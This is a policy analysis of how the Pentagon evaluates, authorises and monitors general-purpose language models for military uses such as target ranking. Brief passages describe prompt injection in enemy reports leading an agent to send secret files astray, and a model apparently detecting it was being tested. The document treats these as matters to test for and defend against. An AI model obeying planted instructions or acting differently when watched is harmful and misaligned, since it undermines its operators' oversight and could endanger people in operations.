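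Security authorisation has the longest published duration. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months. That range is an estimate, not an official average, but they also cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported getting an authorisation in under six months. A supplier that releases a new model every two months would release six during a 12-month review.

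Lawyers can start early, but they can't properly judge a tool until they know how it fails and who will catch the failures. Each time the tool contributes to a strike, US targeting doctrine also requires staff to positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and nearby property, and get a legal review before a commander approves the attack. How long these checks take depends on the strike, and approving the tool in advance does not replace them.

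The strike cell's original estimate of 60 days for testing assumed that it already had cleared testers, accredited computers and a valid authority to operate. A unit without them could wait more than a year before running its first classified test. If the unit applies for clearances and an authority to operate on the same day, it waits only for the slower of the two, but if it applies for one after the other, it could wait more than two years.

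### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and one trial's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a model with failure rate p would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

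For a limit of 1%, n is 299. For a limit of 0.1%, it is 2,995. n is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

These are the smallest possible tests, because they allow no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass a 299-trial test only about 22% of the time. Testers who allow one failure need 473 trials for the same confidence. They have to choose the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good no longer has 95% confidence.

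The amount of checking grows quickly when a general-purpose model has several missions. If a command uses one model for five missions and gets a new version every two months, it has 5 × 6 = 30 combinations of mission and version a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials per combination | Trials a year | Specialists' time at 20 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 8,970 | 2,990 hours |
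| 0.1% | 2,995 | 89,850 | 29,950 hours |

If a specialist works 1,600 hours a year, the first programme needs about two specialists full time and the second about 19. A large command can manage two, but it may not have 19, and they would have no time left for targeting. Software can mark some answers automatically, so many trials can be run with little specialist time, but it can't easily mark a ranking when the right order depends on the commander's plan.

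Not every mission needs the stricter limit. Wallin argued that an AI system for personnel matters should face different tests and criteria from a weapon, and he worried that treating everything alike would slow the Pentagon down. Perhaps only one of the command's five missions could get somebody killed. Testing that one to the 0.1% limit and the other four to 1% would take 6 × 2,995 + 24 × 299 = 25,146 trials a year, less than a third of the larger total.

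### When 299 cases are not 299 trials

The calculation assumes that test cases are independent and resemble those the model will handle in service. Military test cases often meet neither condition.

Cases from one operation tend to share the same analysts, sensors, writing style and mistakes. If the model misreads an abbreviation that one headquarters uses, it may fail on every report from there, and a test without those reports won't reveal the problem. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases that come in groups:

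effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the strike cell's 300 cases come from 30 operations, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3. The 300 cases are then worth about 81 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3.6%, instead of 1%. The correction is rough when failures are rare, but it shows why 30 more operations would help more than 300 more cases from the old ones.

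Similarly, asking the same question in ten different ways shows whether the model is sensitive to wording, but adds little evidence about how it would answer other questions.

No number of ordinary trials can show how reliable a model will be against an opponent. A failure rate describes cases that arrive more or less by chance, but an enemy who discovers a weakness can use it every time. In one test, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Steckler also cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. If a model fails on one report in 10,000 and an enemy learns to write that report, the measured rate no longer shows how often the model will fail. Testers have to search for such weaknesses deliberately, and that search has no natural end.

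Much of the work can still be reused when the supplier changes the model. The definition of a failure, the past cases, the specialists' answers, the human baseline and the scoring software stay valid unless the mission changes. For the 1% limit, the command with five missions would need 8,970 trials a year but only 5 × 299 = 1,495 test cases, and it could reuse many of them the next year. The first evaluation of a mission should therefore take much longer than later ones.

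Test results don't carry over, so testers can't add last year's successes to this year's. They also need to rerun the whole test after a repair, not just the cases that failed. Driverless-car researchers describe a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates others. After training on data from crashes, some cars made such violent evasive manoeuvres that they crashed more often.

Test cases also become less useful with reuse. If engineers see which cases failed and adjust the prompt until they pass, the next score will partly measure how well the prompt fits those cases. Testers can avoid this by keeping some cases secret from the engineers and replacing them from time to time.

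### How much of a model's service does a finished test cover?

Suppose a supplier replaces a model every u days, and evaluating each version takes e days. Testers get the new version h days before the users do. They finish e − h days after fielding, and until then people are using a version whose evaluation isn't complete. The share of service time that a finished evaluation covers is therefore

share = 1 − (e − h) / u

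If the answer is above 1, the testers finished before fielding, so the share is 1. If it is below 0, the supplier replaced the version before the testers finished, so the share is 0.

Suppose u = 60 and h = 30. The head start would be 30 days if testers received a model on its release day and the Pentagon fielded it on the last day its 30-day rule allows.

| Days to evaluate | Days in service before the evaluation is finished | Share of service covered |
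|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 90 | 60 | 0% |

With these inputs, every extra day of testing reduces the coverage by 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points. A 90-day evaluation would not finish while the version is in service, although it may still reveal faults that the next version shares. The strike cell's speed gap of 59 days is e − h in the formula, so if its model also changed every 60 days, a finished evaluation would cover only one day in 60.

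The formula gives an evaluation no value until its last day, but a serious fault may appear on the first morning, and partial results can justify limited use. The formula is also too optimistic in assuming that a test team is free whenever a new version arrives. At 45 days per evaluation, one team can complete about eight a year. The command with five missions needs 30, so it would have to employ four teams or leave most combinations untested.

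### Who does the testing?

The Pentagon has been losing the people it would need for this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half and gave the office seven days to do it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

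Hegseth cut roughly 78,000 civilian posts across the Pentagon in 2025, about 10% of the civilian workforce, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. His stated aim was to "streamline the Federal workforce" and make the government more efficient and responsive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no plan for reviewing the effects.

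He also called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable in a January 2026 speech, reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. He argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Cutting an office's staff can speed up checking if the lost posts produced only paperwork. But if the same evaluations are still required, fewer testers will take longer to do them. If halving a test team doubled the time it needs from 45 days to 90, coverage would fall from 75% to zero, using the inputs above. Hegseth makes a general case for efficiency but doesn't show which testing the Pentagon could do without.

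The Pentagon's own specialists in responsible AI are also short of staff. Their division is part of the department's central AI office, and its job includes building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. It also describes a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort for putting the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice.

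The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete as of April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but hadn't done so by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

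The armed services and defence agencies have to carry out most of the plan themselves, with guidance from the division. The division's three staff could not test 378 uses of AI, and the Pentagon doesn't expect them to. The vacancies mean less help for those organisations, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the shortage has held back further steps that the office had identified. Many of the 29 incomplete efforts concern tools, processes and resources, so they don't amount to 29 untested systems.

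GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks is more likely to find them. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which is more worrying for models that change while in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

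The Pentagon has too few testers of its own, so it relies heavily on suppliers' test results. Kane and Chaudhry call this a "rent-a-bench" model and point out that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. They also say the department cannot independently measure whether Maven has closed the gap with human analysts since 2024.

A supplier's test results may show little about how its model will perform on a mission. In 2025, just after the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, DefenseScoop asked how the department had vetted their models. According to *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official replied that the department would assess risks as part of its prototyping. Anthropic cited its safety testing and its models' places on public leaderboards for resisting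 manipulation and avoiding hallucination. Neither gave an error rate for a military task.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts had allowed. She considers independent assessment a core requirement for military systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, was more open to companies' own tests. He wanted the government to combine them with its own, and said it could do much more if suppliers handed over their model weights. Anthropic said it does not share its weights.

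Shanahan's position is more practical for general-purpose models. A supplier can run many more trials than a small government office, which would gain little by repeating them all. The government's few testers are most useful for tests the supplier can't run, with secret data, real operators and the particular mission. But someone in government must still be able to judge the supplier's work. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies interviewed for another GAO study had limited access to data scientists who could evaluate proposals and assess how AI systems perform.

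### Waiting for evidence and waiting in a queue

A 90-day review may involve 90 days of testing, or one week of testing and 12 weeks of waiting for someone to act. To distinguish testing from waiting, it helps to ask whether anyone will know more about the system by the end of a delay.

| Step | Work that produces evidence | Delay that produces none |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the mission | Operators and testers agree on what counts as a failure | The requirement passes through approval stages designed for hardware |
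| Staff and data | Staff label the data and find out what is missing | Applications and access requests sit in a queue |
| Test set and human baseline | Specialists answer the cases and resolve disagreements | The cases are ready, but no specialist is free |
| Testing with operators | Crews use the tool under realistic pressure | The crew waits for an accredited computer |
| Security authorisation | Reviewers look for weaknesses in this system | One service repeats another's review of the same system |
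| Legal review | Lawyers examine how the tool fails and who checks it | The finished opinion waits for a signature |

Security authorisation contains both kinds of delay. Reviewers may find a real weakness that would let an enemy into the network. But Kane and Chaudhry report that "reciprocity", under which one service is supposed to accept another's authorisation, often still means repeating the whole review. They also note that reviewers examine a fixed version of a system, which the supplier may have replaced before the paperwork is finished. In DefenseScoop (2023), Gregory Allen, who had studied the Pentagon's difficulties in adopting AI, gave Ukraine's lack of authority-to-operate rules as one reason it could field AI so much faster. That explains some of the difference in speed, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses Ukraine's forces accepted in return.

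The Responsible AI Working Council, a forum where Pentagon organisations discuss common problems, is a clearer case of delay without evidence. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four organisations said that during the gap they had run into problems that closer collaboration could have eased.

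Little of this is unique to AI. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the current one in June 2025. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) cites a GAO finding that 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Shanahan told an audience at the Center for a New American Security that the services are very good at testing software that changes in large blocks every couple of years, because the long intervals leave time for several stages of tests. But AI may need updates within hours or days.

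Hegseth's complaint about committee cycles therefore has some merit. The National Academies committee similarly concluded that treating AI requirements like those for traditional hardware would probably cause unnecessary delays, but it also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life. Steckler argues for modernising testing rather than eliminating it, partly because troops won't use systems they don't trust.

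Which kind of delay the Pentagon cuts makes a large difference. Suppose a 90-day evaluation contains 30 days of work, including 299 trials, and 60 days of waiting. If a new version replaces the model every 60 days and the evaluation starts 30 days before the model enters service, it finishes as the model is replaced and covers none of its service. Removing the waiting raises coverage to 100% and keeps all the trials. Halving the testing instead leaves a 75-day evaluation that covers only 25%. With about 150 trials and no failures, the testers could rule out a failure rate of 2%, but not 1%.

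## Can checking be made as fast as adapting?

The 90-day evaluation in the last example contained only 30 days of work, so cutting the queues was enough to shorten it. Other reforms try to shorten the work itself. They help most with security approval and with repeating existing tests. The first evaluation for a new mission is harder to speed up, because specialists still have to supply the right answers and officers still have to try the tool.

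### Faster security approval

A conventional authority to operate covers a system as it stood when reviewers examined it. With continuous authorisation, officials approve how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and new releases that pass the agreed checks can go out without another full review. Provisional authorisation lets a system run before its review is complete. Kane and Chaudhry want provisional authorisation to be the default for models that change often.

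Automated checks can save a lot of time. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) describes a system at Army Cyber Command that assesses uploaded software in about five minutes. The command says it has cut approval from seven months to an average of two hours. One of its officers recalled that in 2021 a one-line code change kept a COVID-19 contact-tracing app in security review for six months.

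These are the command's own figures, and they don't show how many weaknesses the checks miss. The checks also cover only cybersecurity. A scan might find a flaw in the software around the strike cell's model, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which contain no code for a scan to read.

The Pentagon's Software Fast Track is meant to speed up software approval across the department. It began in spring 2025, and officials expected to draft its framework by the end of that July, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon plans to release final SWFT framework in July*. In December the Pentagon published a summary of companies' responses. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes a plan to turn a 90-day sprint into a permanent scheme with common security requirements, outside assessors and automated compliance checks. Finding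 independent assessors with the time and clearances to examine classified software remained a bottleneck, so the scheme could move some of the queue from government reviewers to private ones.

Faster approval doesn't seem to have spread far, since nobody in the mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers reported getting an authorisation in under six months.

Organisations save time when they accept one another's security reviews instead of repeating them. Under an Army memo of 22 July 2026, the service's cybersecurity organisations must do this, according to MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery*. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a broader instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires officials across the department to accept standard, machine-readable security evidence from approved software platforms. If the depot belonged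 to the Air Force and the strike cell to the Army, only the department-wide instruction would help. An organisation that accepts another's review also takes on any flaws the reviewers missed.

Better software alone may not fix the delays. *Outpaced*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes them to legal authorities, competing incentives and governance as well as the process itself. An official who accepts someone else's review may be blamed for a breach but get little credit for the months saved.

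The delays can also lead to deaths. CSET, citing a podcast, quotes Bryon Kroger, a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known problems were waiting for an authority to operate. Kroger now works for Rise8, a software vendor, so he has an interest in faster approval. Still, a slow review leaves the old software in use, with its known faults.

### Rerunning tests automatically

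Many software teams use a delivery pipeline, a program that runs a fixed series of tests on each code change and can send the new version to users if it passes. The same method works for a language model once a test set exists. If the strike cell's model takes one minute per case, 20 copies running side by side can finish 300 cases in 15 minutes.

Federal News Network's *How automated testing helps agencies meet DoD modernization requirements* (2026) argues that many defence agencies lack the time and staff to repeat tests without automation, particularly after recent workforce cuts. The article is promotional, but its claim is plausible for a general-purpose model with several missions, because each mission adds more tests to repeat.

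The September instruction applies this approach to operational testing. Testers must plan early, connect their evaluations to delivery pipelines, and accept automated test results and performance data as evidence if they have "sufficient operational fidelity". Which evidence they accept will depend on how they interpret that phrase. For example, a test that uses old intelligence reports may contain realistic text, but it doesn't reproduce the conditions facing a tired crew with ten minutes to decide.

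The instruction also requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. That requirement covers a model that writes a tool's code or grades its tests, but it doesn't clearly cover the model inside the strike cell's tool. Testers need the same record for that model to know which version their results apply to.

### Testing only what has changed

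In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line and rerun only the tests for those functions. Nobody can do this reliably with a model's weights, so a new version needs the whole test suite.

Other changes are easier to contain. If the server applies a new adapter only to the strike cell's requests, the depot's test results remain valid. If the strike cell adds a batch of documents, testers can concentrate on the search and on cases that might retrieve those documents. But testers should rerun every test for a mission after even a small change to its instructions.

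Testers can also save specialists' time by comparing the old and new versions case by case. Suppose both give the same ranking in 240 of the strike cell's 300 cases. The specialists have already judged those rankings, so they only need to look at the 60 that changed. At 20 minutes each, that takes 20 hours instead of 100.

Suppose the new version's ranking is better in 40 of the 60 cases and worse in 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only a little more than 1% of the time, so the new version is probably better overall. Specialists still need to read the 20 cases that got worse. If the new version moves a hospital up the list in some of them, it may be unacceptable even if it is better overall.

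### Benchmarks built for the mission

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes benchmarks for particular missions and regions, which the Pentagon would use before awarding a contract and again after fielding. A buyer could then compare suppliers on the job it needs done, and testers could reuse the tasks for each new version. But reusing a benchmark doesn't shorten the time it takes to build one.

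CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite, and its most useful idea is the uplift study, which compares people doing the same task with and without AI. A tool that ranks reports could outperform officers when tested alone and still make their work worse if they stop reading the reports. CSIS also wants testers to judge models much as they would junior staff officers, by how well the models interpret a commander's intent and deal with ambiguity. CSIS has already tested whether models tend towards escalation or cooperation in international crises, but the suite is still a proposal.

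Government work is also at an early stage. The Pentagon and the company Scale AI began a benchmarking pilot in February 2024, but the Federation's memo calls the current pilots too ad hoc and narrow. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had published only draft guidance on automated benchmarking of language models.

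NIST also unveiled a new evaluation platform in July. The platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data make it harder for a model to do well by remembering public test questions it saw in training.

The same problem limits how widely the Pentagon can share its benchmarks. CSIS wants universities, non-profits and companies to contribute to a common repository, which would spread the work and expose weak tests. But wide access makes leaks more likely, and an enemy who obtained the strike cell's test cases could study which reports fool the cell's model. Units could share the test format and scoring software while keeping their cases secret.

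Test questions could also leak through the supplier, because a model that runs on the supplier's servers receives every question. For AI services used to develop the Pentagon's own software, the September instruction requires a contractual guarantee that the supplier won't train public or outside models on the Pentagon's prompts. Testers of other military tools would need the same guarantee.

Accreditation by one agency could save others from repeating an evaluation. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot in 2024 to accredit AI models that analyse imagery. Accrediting a model for finding vehicles in satellite pictures would help another unit with the same job, but it would provide little evidence of how well the model ranks targets from written reports.

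### Sandboxes and test ranges

A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a model can work with copied data and simulated tools without affecting real operations. A test range is larger and may include a whole simulated network or an area for live exercises. CSIS compares wargames and simulated theatres of war to wind tunnels, which let engineers create difficult conditions on demand. In one morning, testers can stage 50 cases in which a barracks has become a hospital, while a real campaign might produce one such case in a month.

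A sandbox also allows testing to begin earlier. The strike cell's officers could try an agent that can send messages, and a wrong message would reach only a simulated headquarters. But the sandbox has to be properly closed. In AISI's exercise in July, agents could reach the live internet.

The model may also detect that it is in a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes seemed to in Apollo Research's tests. More realistic data may help, but testers can't be sure they have removed every clue.

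Congress authorised a testing sandbox for the Pentagon, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and not set it up. They suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as hosts for independent testing, since both already do classified evaluations.

### Small releases and monitoring in use

A staged release gives a tool to a few users first and to more if it works well. The Pentagon plans one for software that helps classify and declassify documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Air Force must introduce a limited version within 180 days of 5 October 2026, or by 3 April 2027. If the pilot meets its goals, the tool will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Going from a limited pilot to that role is a big step,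 and intermediate stages would give officials more chances to catch problems that appear only with heavier use.

For the strike cell, the safest first stage is shadow use, in which the tool ranks real targets but nobody acts on its list. Officers choose targets as usual without seeing the list, and testers later compare their choices with the tool's. This needs no special exercise, and there is no artificial test for the model to recognise. The officers' choices aren't always right, so specialists still have to judge the cases where they differ from the tool's.

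A small release limits the harm from a fault but also makes rare faults slower to find. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 rankings, a pilot that produces 200 rankings a day would have to run for about 150 days to have a 95% chance of the failure appearing at least once. At 5,000 rankings a day, the pilot would need only six days, but each ranking could affect a real operation.

The September instruction requires Pentagon organisations to set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. According to the Federation's memo, there is no consensus on how often to retest a model in service.

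Suppose a tool produces 1,000 rankings a day and specialists recheck a random 50, which takes them about 17 hours in total. After a change in the incoming reports, 1% of rankings contain a new serious error. The specialists would need about six days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then the tool would have produced about 60 faulty rankings. Supervisors at a depot might still have time to correct the errors, but after a strike it would be too late.

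Operators can't be relied on to notice failures either. Kane and Chaudhry recall that US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and a Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed. The Patriot had been tested for decades and did a much narrower job than a language model.

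When monitoring finds a serious fault, somebody must be able to switch the tool off, and the unit must be able to work without it. Replacing Claude took seven months, so a right to withdraw a model may be of little use if staff have no fallback. The strike cell could keep the last accepted version ready to run and regularly practise ranking targets by hand.

### AI systems that test other AI systems

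Language models can write test cases, search for prompts that break a tool, and grade its answers. The Army is piloting a similar approach for security reviews. MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* describes how vendors would use commercial AI models to scan their code and prepare evidence for an authority to operate. Army officials would still make the final decision. Vendors would supply their own access to the AI models, so the Army would need to prevent them from choosing one that finds fewer faults.

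An automated grader saves the most time when specialists would otherwise have to read every answer, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a tool gets 10 out of 1,000 rankings wrong. The grader catches nine of them but also wrongly fails about 20 (2%) of the 990 correct rankings. It therefore flags about 29 failures, nearly three times the true number. Specialists can check those 29 in under ten hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

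The wrong ranking that the grader passed is a bigger problem, because nobody will look at it. If the grader and the tool use the same model, they may misread the same reports, and the grader may miss far more errors. Testers can measure how often it misses errors by giving it rankings they know to be wrong. If it catches all 59 in a set of 59, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of errors like those. But real errors may be subtler than the ones testers invent.

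AI-written tests can also be wrong. The September instruction requires them to go through the same review as code that people write, or a similarly rigorous one. Testers should keep the grader's version fixed while they compare two versions of a tool. Otherwise, the score might improve only because the grader has become more lenient.

### A fast procedure for the strike cell

Combining these methods would shorten the strike cell's original 60-day evaluation. The plan below assumes cleared staff, an approved classified computer and 300 past cases. Its durations are illustrative.

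| When | Test | People needed | Result that should block fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, within hours | Software checks the tool's permissions and whether every report it cites exists | An engineer | The tool can alter records or send messages, or it invents a source |
| Day 1, within hours | The tool ranks targets in several hundred made-up cases that include hospitals, schools and planted instructions | An engineer, and a specialist to read the failures | The tool ranks a protected site as a target, or a planted instruction changes the list |
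| Weeks 1 to 4 | Specialists independently rank the targets in the 300 past cases, then discuss their disagreements | Three specialists, for at least 100 hours each | The specialists can't agree on what a good ranking is |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Two crews work through the cases at mission speed, with and without the tool | Two crews, full time | Crews make more serious errors with the tool, or accept bad rankings that testers have planted |
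| Week 5 | Lawyers review the failures and the plan for catching them | Lawyers who have followed the tests since day 1 | Nobody could catch a serious error before an attack |

The commander should agree to the blocking results before the tests start, because a tool that everyone likes is hard to reject afterwards.

The plan saves time by running the two longest steps at the same time. Crews can work on the cases before the specialists have agreed on the answers, since testers need those only for scoring. Each crew does half the cases with the tool and the other half without it. Another crew does the reverse, so every case has a result with and without the tool, and no crew sees the same case twice. At 15 cases a day, each crew needs 20 working days.

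The whole evaluation takes about 36 days, so the speed gap falls from 59 days to 35. More crews could shorten the evaluation further, but they would be away from their normal work. Even when the automated tests finish on the first day, officers need just as long to read and argue about a case.

The next version of the model would need much less testing, which might take a week. Software could rerun the automated tests overnight, specialists could judge only the rankings that had changed, and one crew could spend three days on new cases. If the supplier replaced the model every 60 days and gave testers no early access, a finished evaluation would be available for about 88% of each version's time in service, compared with 40% for the 36-day evaluation.

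### Should capability evaluation remain a separate gate?

Kane and Chaudhry would relax the timing of security approval but not of capability evaluation. They argue that continuous monitoring may be a better guide to a system's security than a report on an outdated version, but that neither shows whether the system does what the supplier claims. In their view, a model with fast security approval still has "no business in a targeting cell" until comparison with analysts has shown that it is accurate.

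They also want the evaluation to be independent of the supplier. The Army's July memo partly conflicts with this, since it directs test organisations to accept suppliers' test data when feasible. National security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology doubted that the government can verify AI companies' claims, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The survey reflects the opinions of 111 respondents, but it supports the case for having someone outside the company run at least some of the tests.

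The two checks are harder to separate for agents. If instructions planted in an enemy's report can make an agent send secret files to the wrong address, that is both a security weakness and a failure to do the job. A provisional security approval could put the agent on the network before anyone has tested for this. Testers should therefore try planted instructions before even a provisional approval, which is possible because those tests run in hours.

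The strongest objection to a gate is that it stops improvements as well as faults. Kroger (2026), in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, gives the example of a fielded system with 100 security weaknesses and a new version with 90. Blocking the new version as insecure leaves users with the worse one. Similarly, officers could be left using a less capable model while a better one waited months for testers. For software in general, the September instruction likewise tells teams to treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates".

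The shortage of evaluators strengthens the objection. Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon can't currently staff the compulsory evaluation they want to keep. Without enough staff, the evaluation would either delay every model or become a formality in which officials approve the supplier's own results.

Kroger's example works because somebody has counted the weaknesses in both versions. Testers can make the same kind of comparison when a supplier updates a model for an existing mission. They have the old results, so they can pass the new version quickly if it does at least as well and introduces no new serious failure. Nobody has made such a count for the strike cell's first ranking tool, where the alternative is officers working without it. Until the crews have tried both, nobody knows which is worse.

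The gate therefore matters most when the mission changes. Using it then would also reserve the few independent evaluators for work that automated comparisons can't do. Routine updates could go through the pipeline, provided that the evaluators, not the development team, hold the secret test cases and set the score that stops a release.

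## What rules apply when a model's mission changes?

Evaluators can concentrate on new missions only if somebody notices that a mission is new. The strike cell wrote a page of instructions and connected a store of reports, but it didn't buy anything, train anything or install a new model. Whether anyone had to examine the tool again depends on which events trigger a review under the rules.

Most rules are triggered by the arrival of a new system, a substantial modification, a new use, or a set date. New instructions give a model a new use but may change nothing else, so a rule tied to purchases or to changes in the weights won't cover them.

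### The Pentagon's January strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. Its best-known target is to deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release". The Pentagon's AI office must arrange this with suppliers, and it must be a primary criterion in buying models.

The target allows testing but leaves little time for it. The strike cell's fast evaluation took about 36 days. Even if testers started on release day, a version fielded on day 30 would be in use for about six days before they finished. The strategy also applies the same 30 days to every mission, whether the model drafts memos or ranks targets.

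The under secretary for research and engineering set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy lists testing and certification, data sharing, and authorities to operate among the areas where the Pentagon must remove obstacles. Some of those obstacles should be removed, such as one service repeating another's security review. But the board could also waive an internal Pentagon rule that every new mission needs a new evaluation, if there were one. It could not waive the operational testing of major weapons programmes, because the law requires it. There is no public list of what the board has waived.

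The strategy also directs the AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Those measures will largely determine which systems get more money. The strike cell's tool would do well on speed and use from the first day, and would do badly only if someone counted its wrong rankings as part of its effect on the mission.

### NSPM-11 and reuse across missions

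President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his policy on AI in national security, on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

The adaptation pillar of NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and share the results "to support multiple missions where possible". It also requires them to choose technology that suits its intended use, and the assurance pillar requires rigorous testing and evaluation. NSPM-11 doesn't specify whether agencies must test a model again when they use it for a second mission.

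Its definitions give testers an argument that it does. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and a new mission usually brings new conditions. Robustness includes performing well outside the intended conditions, so an agency claiming its model was robust enough to reuse would need evidence from outside the original mission. But this is an inference from two definitions, and a commander in a hurry could read them differently.

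NSPM-11 does contain one rule triggered by modification. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would cover a supplier that quietly replaced the strike cell's model, but not the officers who rewrote the instructions, because they work for the government.

The 30-day target comes from the January strategy, though people sometimes attribute it to NSPM-11. NSPM-11 calls for advanced models "without delay" but does not set a number of days for fielding one. Section 5(f) of the memorandum gave the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI.

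*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. EPIC, a privacy group, is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calling the memorandum's commitments to constitutional rights lip service. The memorandum removed a set of rules that depended on how agencies used AI, but it did not remove every safeguard, since its assurance pillar is a real instruction to test.

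### The use-based rules that NSPM-11 replaced

The rules came with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. A framework published alongside it sorted AI by use rather than by model.

The rules prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies could not remove humans from decisions critical to the president's control of nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if trained people oversaw it and the agency had tested it rigorously for that well-defined use.

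A second category, high-impact uses, was allowed with conditions. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to matters such as national security, human rights or safety. Examples included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor it, but senior AI officials could waive some of the requirements.

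Under this framework, the depot's summaries would probably not have counted as high-impact. The strike cell's rankings probably would have, once officers relied on them to choose targets. If the tool also estimated civilian deaths, the condition on casualty estimates would have applied. New instructions alone could therefore have triggered a review.

The framework had a weakness, because the strike cell would have had to recognise its own use as high-impact. Its officers could have said that the list was one input among many and not a "principal basis" for anything. NSM-25 was still in force when the Iran campaign began on 28 February 2026. The public accounts don't show whether anyone classed Claude's work in Maven as a high-impact use or applied the required tests, and the framework is little help if outsiders can't check this.

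The Pentagon's ethical principles are also tied to how a model is used. A 2021 memo turned them into six tenets for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's October audit, told KJZZ that the tenets are "not a department instruction", although staff understood that they mattered. Four of the ten project officials her team surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. A unit that gives a model a new mission without retesting it may therefore be ignoring one of the principles without breaking a rule.

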